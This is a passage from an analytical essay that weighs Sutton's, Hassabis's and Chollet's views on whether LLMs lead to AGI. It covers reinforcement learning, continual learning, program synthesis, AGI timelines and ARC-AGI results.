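Reasoning models are the most important test of Sutton's argument, because they learn partly by trial and error. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method similar to the one behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek took a pretrained LLM, gave it no human-written solutions to imitate, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. It reported that the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American school students.

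Silver and Sutton saw this as support for their view. In April 2025, they wrote that the move to experience "may have already started", even for LLMs, and cited DeepSeek's work and DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof, which was also built on a pretrained language model, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Yet five months later, Sutton told Patel that LLMs were "exactly starting in the wrong place".

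RL-trained models have improved a great deal since then, as measured by the FrontierMath scores and METR's time horizons. Sutton's description of an LLM doesn't fit a coding agent whose reward in training depends on whether its program works. Such an agent has a goal, some of its actions are better than others, and the result provides a ground truth.

Two of Sutton's objections still apply. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so an agent keeps what it learns while working only in its notes. People also still design most of the training tasks and the tests that provide the rewards. Javed asked who would generate the synthetic data if all the engineers at the big companies went on holiday, and one could ask the same about training tasks.

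Patel thinks LLMs can be the foundation for learning from experience. RL can only reinforce a success if the model sometimes succeeds. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, ten tokens long. A network that picks at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would find it once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A pretrained model that is right once in a hundred attempts succeeds often enough for RL to begin.

In *Thoughts on Sutton*, published after the interview, Patel cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels. Patel's point is that pretraining data, like a fuel, can run out and still have been necessary for building what replaces it. Patel also would not be surprised if some form of fine-tuning during use eventually gave LLMs continual learning.

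One of Sutton's two reasons for rejecting pretrained models as a prior for RL was that a prior requires a ground truth. But he also said that RL can use knowledge provided by people, because the reward defines the right action and the agent can check the knowledge against it. By that standard, a pretrained model becomes a usable prior as soon as RL begins.

His other reason was historical. He saw nothing wrong in principle with starting from human knowledge and adding scalable methods later, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers become attached to the first approach. This seems a weak reason to expect failure now that LLM companies have put so much effort into RL. In Javed's more persuasive version, a new kind of learning algorithm would probably perform worse than LLMs for some time, and a company with a product to sell may not be willing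 to wait.

### Imitation in children and animals

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about whether people learn by imitation. Patel thought it obvious that children copy the sounds their parents make and, later, the skills of the adults around them. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy the last and perhaps make small improvements.

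Sutton said that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with nobody to copy. He accepted Henrich's account but called imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton's narrower argument, which is harder to answer, is that supervised learning shows the learner the exact output it should have produced, but a child learning to speak doesn't get this. A child who hears "Paris" hears the sound but not the muscle movements that make it, and has to find those by trying. Javed notes that even a perfect copy of Sutton's movements would produce a different sound in another person's mouth.

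The two kinds of learning can work together, as they do in songbirds. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks, using trial and error to find the movements that make its own song match.

Imitation also seems to matter more for people than Sutton allows. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, making it clear which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped those steps, but the children still copied them. Copying every step is a good way to learn a procedure such as Henrich's seal hunt, where the reason for each step may not be visible.

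The point about muscles does not apply to LLMs. A model outputs the same kind of tokens as the human text it trains on, so that text supplies the exact output it should have produced. Robots can have this advantage too, because a person can operate the robot by remote control and record every motor command. Animals may learn as they do partly because they have no such recordings.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objects to the comparison with animals for another reason. Zvi summarises Karpathy's view in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*: animals do not start from nothing, because evolution has already given them much of their ability. AI companies are not running evolution, and in a passage that Willison quotes, Karpathy says they are building "ghosts", which begin by imitating people and might become more like animals over time. If he is right, pretraining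 is a crude replacement for what evolution gave the squirrel, and a learner that starts without either would be at a disadvantage.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, now both have companies. In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab ultimately aims to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as it runs, using only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that the company would start with very few people, because few researchers share its view.

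Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips for what it calls "superlearners", according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Silver's approach to RL relies on a great deal of hardware, while Sutton hopes better algorithms will make most of it unnecessary.

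As of early December 2026, neither company seems to have published a result that outsiders could compare with an LLM's. Both are less than a year into their work, so this is weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

Sutton has made few forecasts specific enough to score. He did not say when LLMs would reach the limits of human data or when another kind of system would overtake them. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* called the transition "imminent" but gave no date. It correctly predicted that RL would become much more important, but so far the biggest gains have come from applying RL to LLMs.

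Two forecasts from the Sequoia interview have rough deadlines. In one, Sutton hopes to have "massively superior" continual deep learning within "the next couple years", or by about the end of 2028. A fair test would be a large network that learns from a single stream of experience, keeps its old skills and performs about as well as one trained in the usual way.

Javed thinks that a trillion-parameter agent could run on 20 watts in five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036. Sutton supported this by assuming that computers double in efficiency every 18 months, which would make them about 10 times as efficient in five years and 100 times in ten. On that assumption, Oak Lab would need a design that could run today on 200 watts to meet the earlier date, or 2,000 watts to meet the later one. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, it would improve only 32-fold in ten years, and the design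 would have to run on 640 watts today to meet the later date. Javed believes that the right algorithm could already use less than 2,000 watts, but Oak Lab has yet to demonstrate one.

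## Hassabis and the missing breakthroughs

Unlike LeCun and Sutton, who want to build intelligence in a new way, Demis Hassabis wants to build on the industry's current approach. He expects foundation models, the broad class that includes LLMs, to be a main part of AGI, and thinks that getting there may take one or two more breakthroughs. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that he ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet sells foundation models, so he has a commercial reason to favor them, but LeCun and Sutton also have companies to promote.

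### His wording since 2023

In May 2023 Hassabis said at a Wall Street Journal event that AGI could arrive in a few years, perhaps within a decade. In February 2024 he told Patel that large multimodal models would be part of the final system but probably not enough by themselves. He expected to add planning and search, as DeepMind had done in AlphaGo. That autumn he thought AGI would take two or three more big innovations.

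By January 2026 Hassabis was talking about "one or two" missing breakthroughs. In a Davos interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he said that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that if pushed he would bet that something new was needed. He rejected LeCun's view that large language models are a dead end. He thought the only open question was whether they are a key component of AGI or the whole of it.

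Three months later he was less sure that anything was missing. In an April interview at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he put the odds that one or two big ideas are still needed at "about 50-50". Otherwise, incremental improvements to existing techniques would be enough to reach general intelligence. He has been vaguer elsewhere about the number of missing ideas, once allowing for "a small handful, less than five".

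His dates have moved in both directions.

| When he spoke | Time to AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Spring 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

TIME called the spring 2025 forecast rather pessimistic by the industry's standards. The May 2026 forecast comes from a talk at Stanford, transcribed by McDowell (2026). The latest forecast comes from a Wall Street Journal profile, which Kanchwala summarises in *'It's Soon'*. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis told the newspaper. The new dates are nearer than those he gave in January 2026, but they fall inside the window he gave in January 2025.

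In Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave two timelines for AGI that are hard to reconcile. In a discussion transcribed by the World Economic Forum, the moderator reminded him that he had given AGI a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he said he was still on about the same timeline. He also said AGI was at least five years off, which would mean 2031 at the earliest. He was probably speaking loosely, and his forecasts are best read as "around 2030", give or take a few years.

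Hassabis seems to have moved his date for AGI earlier without loosening his definition. In January he defined AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists, as well as physical skill. Kanchwala reports much the same definition in October, without the physical skill. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes his confidence partly to progress in autonomous agents. It also reports that he admits to using a more urgent tone so that governments and economists will take AGI seriously, which is a reason to give his shorter dates a little less weight.

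### Continual learning and memory

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post that collects his remarks, notes that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. Long-term memory lets an employee recall that a client complained in March, while continual learning lets them write better letters to clients after a year of practice, even if they may not be able to say what they learned.

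Hassabis told Kantrowitz that ideally an agent's experience would change the model itself, and that nobody had worked out how to do this. By that standard, the agent should still be better at the job after someone deletes its notes, and should have lost none of its old skills. An employer would probably accept less, and call the problem solved if an agent improved as much in its first three months as a new hire does.

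Current agents use four main substitutes. The simplest is a long context window, which keeps everything in the model's input. A standard LLM compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Models also tend to use long inputs badly. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found them less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Hassabis calls the approach "duct tape". He points out that a million tokens hold only about 20 minutes of live video, while a useful assistant might need to follow a month or two of someone's life. At that rate, a month of video at 16 hours a day would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

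Compaction lets a model keep working on a task that would otherwise overfill its context window. When the window is nearly full, the model writes a summary, and the harness replaces the older text with it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work this way in November 2025 and reported that it could work on one task for more than 24 hours. But the model writes each summary before it is clear what the rest of the task will require, so it may leave out details that are needed later.

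Saved notes carry over from one session to the next. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a note-keeping tool, combined with automatic deletion of old search results, improved an agent's performance on a long search task by 39%. Deletion alone improved it by 29%, so deletion helped more than the notes did. Retrieval, the remaining substitute, works well when the agent has something specific to search for, and badly when the useful fact is a warning filed under another subject. Hassabis similarly says that even with perfect storage, finding what matters for the decision at hand still takes effort.

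These methods work well within a single task, and agents can now finish some jobs that take a person a week. They work much less well from one task to the next. In the recurring puzzles described earlier, agents' own notes barely helped them, and scores on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 also depend on memory settings. The evidence supports Hassabis's claim that something is missing, but it doesn't show whether the remedy is a new idea or better training in taking notes.

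Changing a model's weights risks catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, favours the brain's apparent solution of replaying important episodes during sleep and combining them with existing knowledge. DeepMind's 2013 Atari system did something similar by storing past moves and training on a mixture of old and new ones. Some developers now run "dream cycles", in which an agent reviews the day's work at night, though this usually only reorganises its notes and leaves its weights unchanged.

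*Titans*, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, comes closer to what he wants. The weights of its small memory network keep changing as the model reads, and change more when the text is surprising. The researchers tested it at up to 760 million parameters, far below the size of a leading LLM, and mostly on recall within one long input. The mechanism is promising, but learning on the job for months would be a much harder test.

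### Planning, consistency and world models

Hassabis's example of long-term planning is a student who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He told Kantrowitz that current systems can plan only over short periods. To plan over months or years, an agent would have to choose its own intermediate goals and give up the ones that stopped making sense.

METR's time horizons are the closest thing to a measurement. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in mid-2028, and four working years in early 2029. That would match Hassabis's latest forecast without any breakthrough. But the extrapolation is long, and it assumes that a year-long project is a bigger version of a week-long one. Most of METR's tasks also come with the goal already chosen.

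Hassabis said at Y Combinator that consistency may need only "one or two tweaks". He likes to play chess against Gemini, Google's main family of models, and read its reasoning. Sometimes it identifies a move as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays the move anyway. He suspects that models lack some ability to examine their own reasoning, and suggests monitoring that reasoning and intervening partway through.

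Comparing a model's 80% and 50% time horizons is one way to score this item. The two differed about twelvefold for Claude Opus 4.6. A more consistent model would have a smaller gap even if its 50% horizon stayed the same. Running a model several times and taking a vote helps when its errors are random, but much less on tasks where it fails every time.

Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AGI will need a world model for robots and long-term planning, but he expects to get one from generated video. He argues that Veo, Google's video generator, must have some intuitive grasp of physics to show liquids and objects behaving plausibly. He also works on world models such as Genie, and he plans to merge these abilities into Gemini instead of replacing it. The world-model problem would be solved when a robot could rehearse an unfamiliar chore in its model and then usually do it right. Hassabis admits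 that looking right to a viewer is a lower standard, because the videos are not physically accurate.

### Original invention

Hassabis sees coming up with questions as the hardest of the missing abilities. "Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve," he told Kantrowitz, referring to the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He wants a system that could propose a deep conjecture, start a new genre of art or, in an older example of his, invent Go instead of playing it.

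Hassabis proposes an Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The criterion is unusually clear and rules out the objection that the model had read the answer. But it limits the model to very little text. Researchers in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a historical model with a version whose knowledge ends in 1913, on 80 billion tokens, about a five-hundredth of the largest corpora discussed above. If such a model failed the test, we could not tell whether it lacked creativity or just data.

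Almost every human would fail too. Hassabis answers that the human brain can evidently do it, even if few brains have, so a system with all human abilities should be able to. That follows from his definition of AGI, but his definition is much harder to meet than one that only requires a system to do most people's jobs.

LLMs have since helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which weakens the claim that they only recombine familiar methods. These results do not meet Hassabis's standard, because people had posed the problems. The usual substitute for a model that poses its own problems is to have one generate many hypotheses and let a program or a person choose among them. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with computer programs, keeping the ones that score best and using an LLM to modify them. A person still has to write the scoring rule, which is often the creative part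 in science.

### Sutskever and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that AI was returning to an "age of research". He thought the main thing models lacked was the ability to generalise well. A model can win programming contests but, when asked to fix a bug, can introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. He compared such a model to a student who practises contest problems for 10,000 hours but is less able in a later career than a talented student who practised for 100.

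Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive between 2030 and 2045. After some listeners took him to mean that progress would stop, he wrote that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. His position is close to Hassabis's, but he is less confident about the date and thinks what is missing is more basic.

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy responded to people who had called 2025 "the year of agents" by saying it would be the decade of agents. He thought it would take about a decade before a company could employ an agent like an intern. He said agents weren't intelligent enough and still needed continual learning, better handling of images and other media, and computer use. He thought these problems were solvable but difficult, so his forecast was based more on slow engineering than on a missing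 idea.

Some items on that list have improved quickly. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have since. Computer use has also improved, as measured by OSWorld. Neither Karpathy nor Sutskever seems to have replaced his original date, though Karpathy's February remark is hard to reconcile with ten years of slow progress, at least in programming.

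### What counts as a breakthrough

Hassabis would be wrong about the key component if a system with no foundation model in it reached AGI, and his October forecast would fail if 2029 ended without AGI by his definition. His claim about breakthroughs is much harder to test. Because it is an even-odds forecast, its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, would be 0.25 either way. He also told Kantrowitz that scaling up "involves innovation", so almost any advance could be counted as either scaling or a breakthrough.

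Whether reasoning models count as a breakthrough depends on the definition. If a breakthrough has to be a new idea, they were engineering, because all the main ingredients were old. Researchers had been training networks by rewarding successful attempts since at least 1992, and prompting LLMs to write out their steps became common in 2022. The underlying network hardly changed. In a talk at Y Combinator, Hassabis described thinking modes as ideas from AlphaGo coming back.

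A different test is whether the old method could have produced the same result with the same extra computation. DeepSeek reported that the RL stage for R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million to train the model it started from. That extra 3.6% of computation produced the large gain in AIME score described earlier, whereas another 3.6% of pretraining would have changed very little. Reasoning models were a breakthrough by this test, and I think it is the better one, because a forecast depends on whether companies could have got the same result by spending more.

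That reading is fairly favorable to Hassabis. In February 2024 he expected to need planning on top of large models, and RL-trained reasoning supplied at least part of it. He also later lowered his count of the innovations still needed, from two or three to an even chance of one or two. But he has not said which one he dropped, and we learn little from an estimate he can revise without giving a reason.

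Hassabis's own experience is a reason to be cautious about such lists. He told the Stanford audience that the one scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the networks behind LLMs, learned language from the internet without acting in the world. He now suspects that language is more grounded in reality than linguists thought, and that human feedback adds a little more grounding. A list of missing ingredients written in 2015 might well have included learning language by acting in the world, and developers would have made progress without solving that problem.

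The same could happen with continual learning. According to the forum post on his remarks, researchers have worked on most of his items for decades, so a solution within a few years looks optimistic. That is a good objection if AGI requires solving each problem as researchers posed it. But if an agent with fixed weights and very good notes could do everything a person can, Hassabis would be right about foundation models, and the breakthrough in learning would be unnecessary.

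## Chollet on novelty and program synthesis

Hassabis lists several abilities that LLMs still lack, but François Chollet focuses mainly on the ability to work out quickly, from very few examples, how to handle something new. He doubts that larger networks will acquire this ability, and wants software that writes a small program for each new problem.

### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by writing their own knowledge into it or giving it unlimited practice. A high score is therefore little evidence of how well the system would learn something else. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

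Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its priors (what it starts with) and its experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Leaving out an average over possible training histories, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × D / (P + E)]

P is the fraction of a task's solution that the system contained at the start. E is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured on the same scale. E can exceed 1 because information counts again if the system failed to absorb it the first time. D, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution that the system could not get from either its starting knowledge or the simplest program that works in training.

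Suppose two systems learn a card game and end up equally good at it. Both have P = 0.1 and D = 0.5, but the first needed E = 0.4 and the second E = 1.9. Dividing D by P + E gives 1.0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent at the game, but observers couldn't tell this from how well the two systems play.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can find. An LLM could still score well under the formula if its weights contained only general knowledge and it solved the puzzle from two examples. If its weights already contained the solution, D would be close to zero and so would the score. The dispute is therefore about how much of each solution was in the training data, which most companies keep secret.

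Chollet also answered in advance the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine succeeds. In his view, a chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence and is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, argues that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but probably not all that people mean by the word. Chollet had already accepted that other definitions could be valid, and had offered his own as a useful guide for research.

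### The store of patterns

Chollet described an LLM to Patel as a huge memory that fills in the gaps between what it has stored. In his account, training stores many small program templates, such as the steps for solving a word problem about fractions. When a user asks a similar question, the model retrieves the closest template and puts in the new numbers. For Chollet, intelligence is the ability to write a new program when no stored one fits.

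Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said in 2024 that LLMs could handle shifts of three or five, which are common online, but failed at nine, even though the rule is the same.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet explained why more data would not help by describing a lookup table that answers each new case with the stored answer to the most similar old one. Adding entries raises the table's score by filling gaps, but it still fails on cases that resemble none of its entries. Chollet thought deep learning worked in much the same way. He argued that training can never cover everything a system will meet, because the number of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing.

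The comparison is weak in one respect, because the table's rule for judging similarity is fixed, while a network's improves with training, so the network can treat two problems as alike even if they share no words. Chollet conceded part of this to Patel. He said that LLMs have to compress what they learn, so they build new skills from pieces they already have, and that this produces some real generalisation. But he thought this generalisation would always be local, because the model is "a big parametric curve".

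That may be right about one pass through the network. But a reasoning model can write down a procedure, try it and change it, which is much more like programming than like reading a value off a curve. Given a cipher with a shift of nine, it can move the letters one at a time or write a few lines of code.

Chollet has changed his account accordingly. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a 2025 talk in which he called 2024 a turning point, because systems had begun to adapt to a problem while working on it. He included both program synthesis and models that build a chain of reasoning. In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, an interview published by Fast Company Middle East, he said that models have more knowledge than a person but "very low ability to recombine" it when faced with something new. This claim is about degree, so it fits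 the newer models better but is harder to test.

Some of Chollet's explanations would fit almost any result. When Patel mentioned that Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a dictionary and a grammar book, Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template somewhere in its training data. But he did say he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. He also said that if an LLM scored 80% on ARC, without training designed to anticipate the test puzzles, LLMs would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI.

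His expectations about programming now look wrong. Patel asked when a manager would notice that a newly hired programmer was an LLM, and Chollet said probably on the first day. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of a March 2026 interview, he attributes the later success of coding agents to training with automatic checks such as unit tests, which need not make them better at handling novelty. This explanation fits the models' weaker results on work that is hard to check, but it is less convincing for their work on open problems in mathematics. The models may have combined known techniques, but most mathematicians do the same, and Chollet says that people proving theorems rely heavily on the shapes of proofs they have seen.

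### Program synthesis on one puzzle

A program synthesiser receives a description of what a program must do, often as a few examples of inputs and outputs, and searches for a program that does it. ARC puzzles also specify a task through a few such examples. They use up to ten colours and grids as large as 30 by 30, but a smaller puzzle is enough to show the method. Here 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red, and slashes separate the rows.

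| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 002 / 002 / 002 |
| Example 2 | 110 / 000 / 000 | 022 / 000 / 000 |
| Test | 100 / 010 / 010 | ? |

The synthesiser needs a language of operations. Suppose the language has six: mirror left to right, mirror top to bottom, rotate a quarter turn, rotate a half turn, move everything down a row, and turn blue cells red.

The synthesiser first tries all six one-step programs on example 1, and all fail. It then tries the 36 two-step programs. Four give the right output. Each of these turns blue cells red and applies either the left-to-right mirror or the half turn, in either order. On example 2, the half turn puts the red cells in the bottom row, which is wrong, so only the two programs with the mirror remain. Both turn the test grid into 002 / 020 / 020, and the synthesiser gives that as its answer.

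It has learned the rule from two examples, and the program would work just as well on a grid of a thousand cells. The hard part is choosing the operations, since no combination of these six could solve a puzzle about counting objects. In his 2019 outline, Chollet called for a language that covered objects, counting, simple geometry and contact, all of which he thinks people understand from birth or soon after. He considered building it critical to progress towards AGI. Sutton would object that this is another case of researchers building in human knowledge.

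Several different programs may fit all the examples, so the synthesiser also needs a way to choose among them. Chollet warned in his 2019 paper against relying on the shortest one. Suppose that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both, but it fails if the next case is −0.1 and the right label is true. Copying the label of the nearest known number would give the right answer, but that program is longer because it has to store the data.

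### How the search grows

A language with k operations has kⁿ programs of n steps. The table is for a language with 100 operations and a computer that tests a million programs a second. In the last column, a neural network suggests five operations at each step and the computer tries only those. This column excludes the time the network takes.

| Steps | All programs | Time to test them | Time with five suggestions per step |
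|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds | Under 0.0001 seconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 100 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years | 10 seconds |

Chollet sees deep learning and program search as complementary. Deep learning needs a lot of data, but it finds a solution quickly because the error shows which way to adjust each parameter. Program search needs very little data but far too much computation. He therefore wants one network to suggest the next operation and another to judge whether a half-finished program looks promising.

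The suggestions have to be good. If the right operation is among the five 95% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, all ten steps of the right program will be available only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). LeCun uses the same formula for accumulating errors, though a failed search can start over with a longer list of suggestions.

Chollet would also keep a growing library of useful parts, much as a programmer does. Suppose the library adds 100 combined operations to the original 100, and these reduce a ten-step solution to five steps. Testing all 3.2 × 10¹¹ possible programs would then take about four days instead of 3 million years, even with no network to guide the search.

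Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods. One network produces a candidate program, and a second network runs it in a way that lets gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, improve the program. They report that this works better than in-context learning or retraining a model on each problem when tasks require new combinations of familiar parts.

### Ndea

The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reports that Chollet left Google after ten years and founded a research lab, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Ndea said in its launch statement that its first goal was to merge deep learning with program synthesis. A company profile on the jobs site Zero G Talent compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in about 2012. It says other leading labs are exploring program synthesis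 but mostly regard it as a small part of what AGI needs, whereas Ndea considers it as important as deep learning.

By March 2026 the plan sounded more radical. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), the podcast interview that Summify summarises, lists replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs among its topics. Ndea wants to rebuild machine learning on the shortest possible models rather than add a layer to LLMs.

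A falling stone shows the difference. Without air resistance, it falls 4.9t² metres in t seconds. A common kind of neural network, trained on the first ten seconds, will fit them well but then continue in roughly a straight line, predicting that the stone will have fallen about 1,470 metres after 20 seconds. The correct distance is 1,960 metres. The formula is correct both during the first ten seconds and after them, and only one number in it, 4.9, has to be learned.

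Gradient descent cannot find such a formula by itself, because no small adjustment leads from "mirror" to "half turn", and one wrong operation can make a nearly correct program useless. Chollet wants to replace it with what he calls "symbolic descent", which relies on the principle that the shortest model of the data is the most likely to hold for new cases. This principle seems to conflict with his 2019 warning, but the two are compatible if the language already contains the right concepts, because the choice of language determines which programs are short. The language, or a method for learning it, therefore becomes even more important.

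Many abilities may have no short program. Nobody has found one for recognising a cat or translating a joke. Chollet allows for this by supposing that AGI could be fewer than 10,000 lines of code that draw on a large store of knowledge. But the most practical store might be an LLM, which would then still be a large part of the system.

Ndea's podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, discusses a paper on breaking examples into smaller pieces before searching for a program, and includes an interview with Céline Hocquette of Ndea's technical staff. The method made it easier to learn programs for strings, lists and ARC-style puzzles from a few examples. The paper dates from August 2024, before Ndea launched, and does not test symbolic descent. A score for symbolic descent on a benchmark also used to test LLMs would be more useful evidence.

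### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tested how far program search can get without a neural network. Its system, AlexNot, evolves a population of programs and favours those that compress a puzzle's examples best. Built-in pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder 2025 version of ARC. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger say AlexNot did about as well as the top three entries in the 2025 contest and was over 5,000 times cheaper. Their figure works out to about 0.4 cents per processor-hour, which is low even for rented computers, but at ten times that price AlexNot would still be hundreds of times cheaper than those entries.

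The best LLM systems have since scored far higher. Still, the result shows that a search that uses little compute can solve some puzzles designed to resist memorisation, and that every step of the solution can be made readable. Combining AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, produced 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won with about 24%, but on a different set of puzzles, so it is hard to tell exactly how much AlexNot added.

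A second version rediscovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from a small amount of noisy data. Case and Danger see AlexNot as evidence that mixed systems should have a larger symbolic part, which is close to what Ndea proposed at its launch. They do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

### Chollet's dates

In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years, but he gave no arrival date. In August 2025 he said he had shortened his own timeline from about ten years to about five. The main reason seems to have been the turning point he described in his talk that year.

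He had not changed his mind about pretraining. Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract for a workshop talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". His latest forecast seems to be from March 2026, when, according to Summify, he put AGI at around 2030 and expected ARC to have reached its sixth or seventh version by then. In October, Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated his line about OpenAI in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but Chollet had made the remark in 2024.

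In the March interview, Chollet gave Ndea's approach only about a 10–15% chance of success. If he also expects AGI around 2030, he must expect it to come mostly from other people's work, and most of the field's money and researchers are still devoted to LLMs. He may think LLM researchers will add enough search and adaptation to make the result a different kind of system. But if a pretrained token predictor is still at the system's core, LLMs will have led to AGI, contrary to his description of them as an "off-ramp".

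The new date also makes the claim about OpenAI harder to believe. If AGI arrives in 2030 after a delay of five to ten years, it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025. Few researchers thought that likely at the time, and in his 2019 paper Chollet described the study of general AI as "still in its infancy".

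## What happened on the ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's claim that LLMs cannot cope with new problems is easier to check than most of the critics' claims, because he published a test of it. ARC-AGI, originally called ARC, consists of puzzles that ordinary people can solve but cannot prepare for in detail. When Chollet called LLMs an off-ramp on the path to general intelligence in June 2024, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4o, solved about one puzzle in twenty. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Knoop, has since released two harder versions, and systems built on LLMs have reached high scores on both.

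### Puzzles, games and hidden test sets

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of grid puzzles like the one worked through earlier. The second version uses harder rules, often several at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no instructions and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent scores 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

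ARC Prize publishes some puzzles and games for practice and keeps two other sets hidden. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, where the companies could record them. It uses the private set for its annual contest on the data-science site Kaggle, where entries run without internet access so that the puzzles stay secret. Scores on the public set are the weakest evidence, because developers can keep adjusting a system until it does well on that set.

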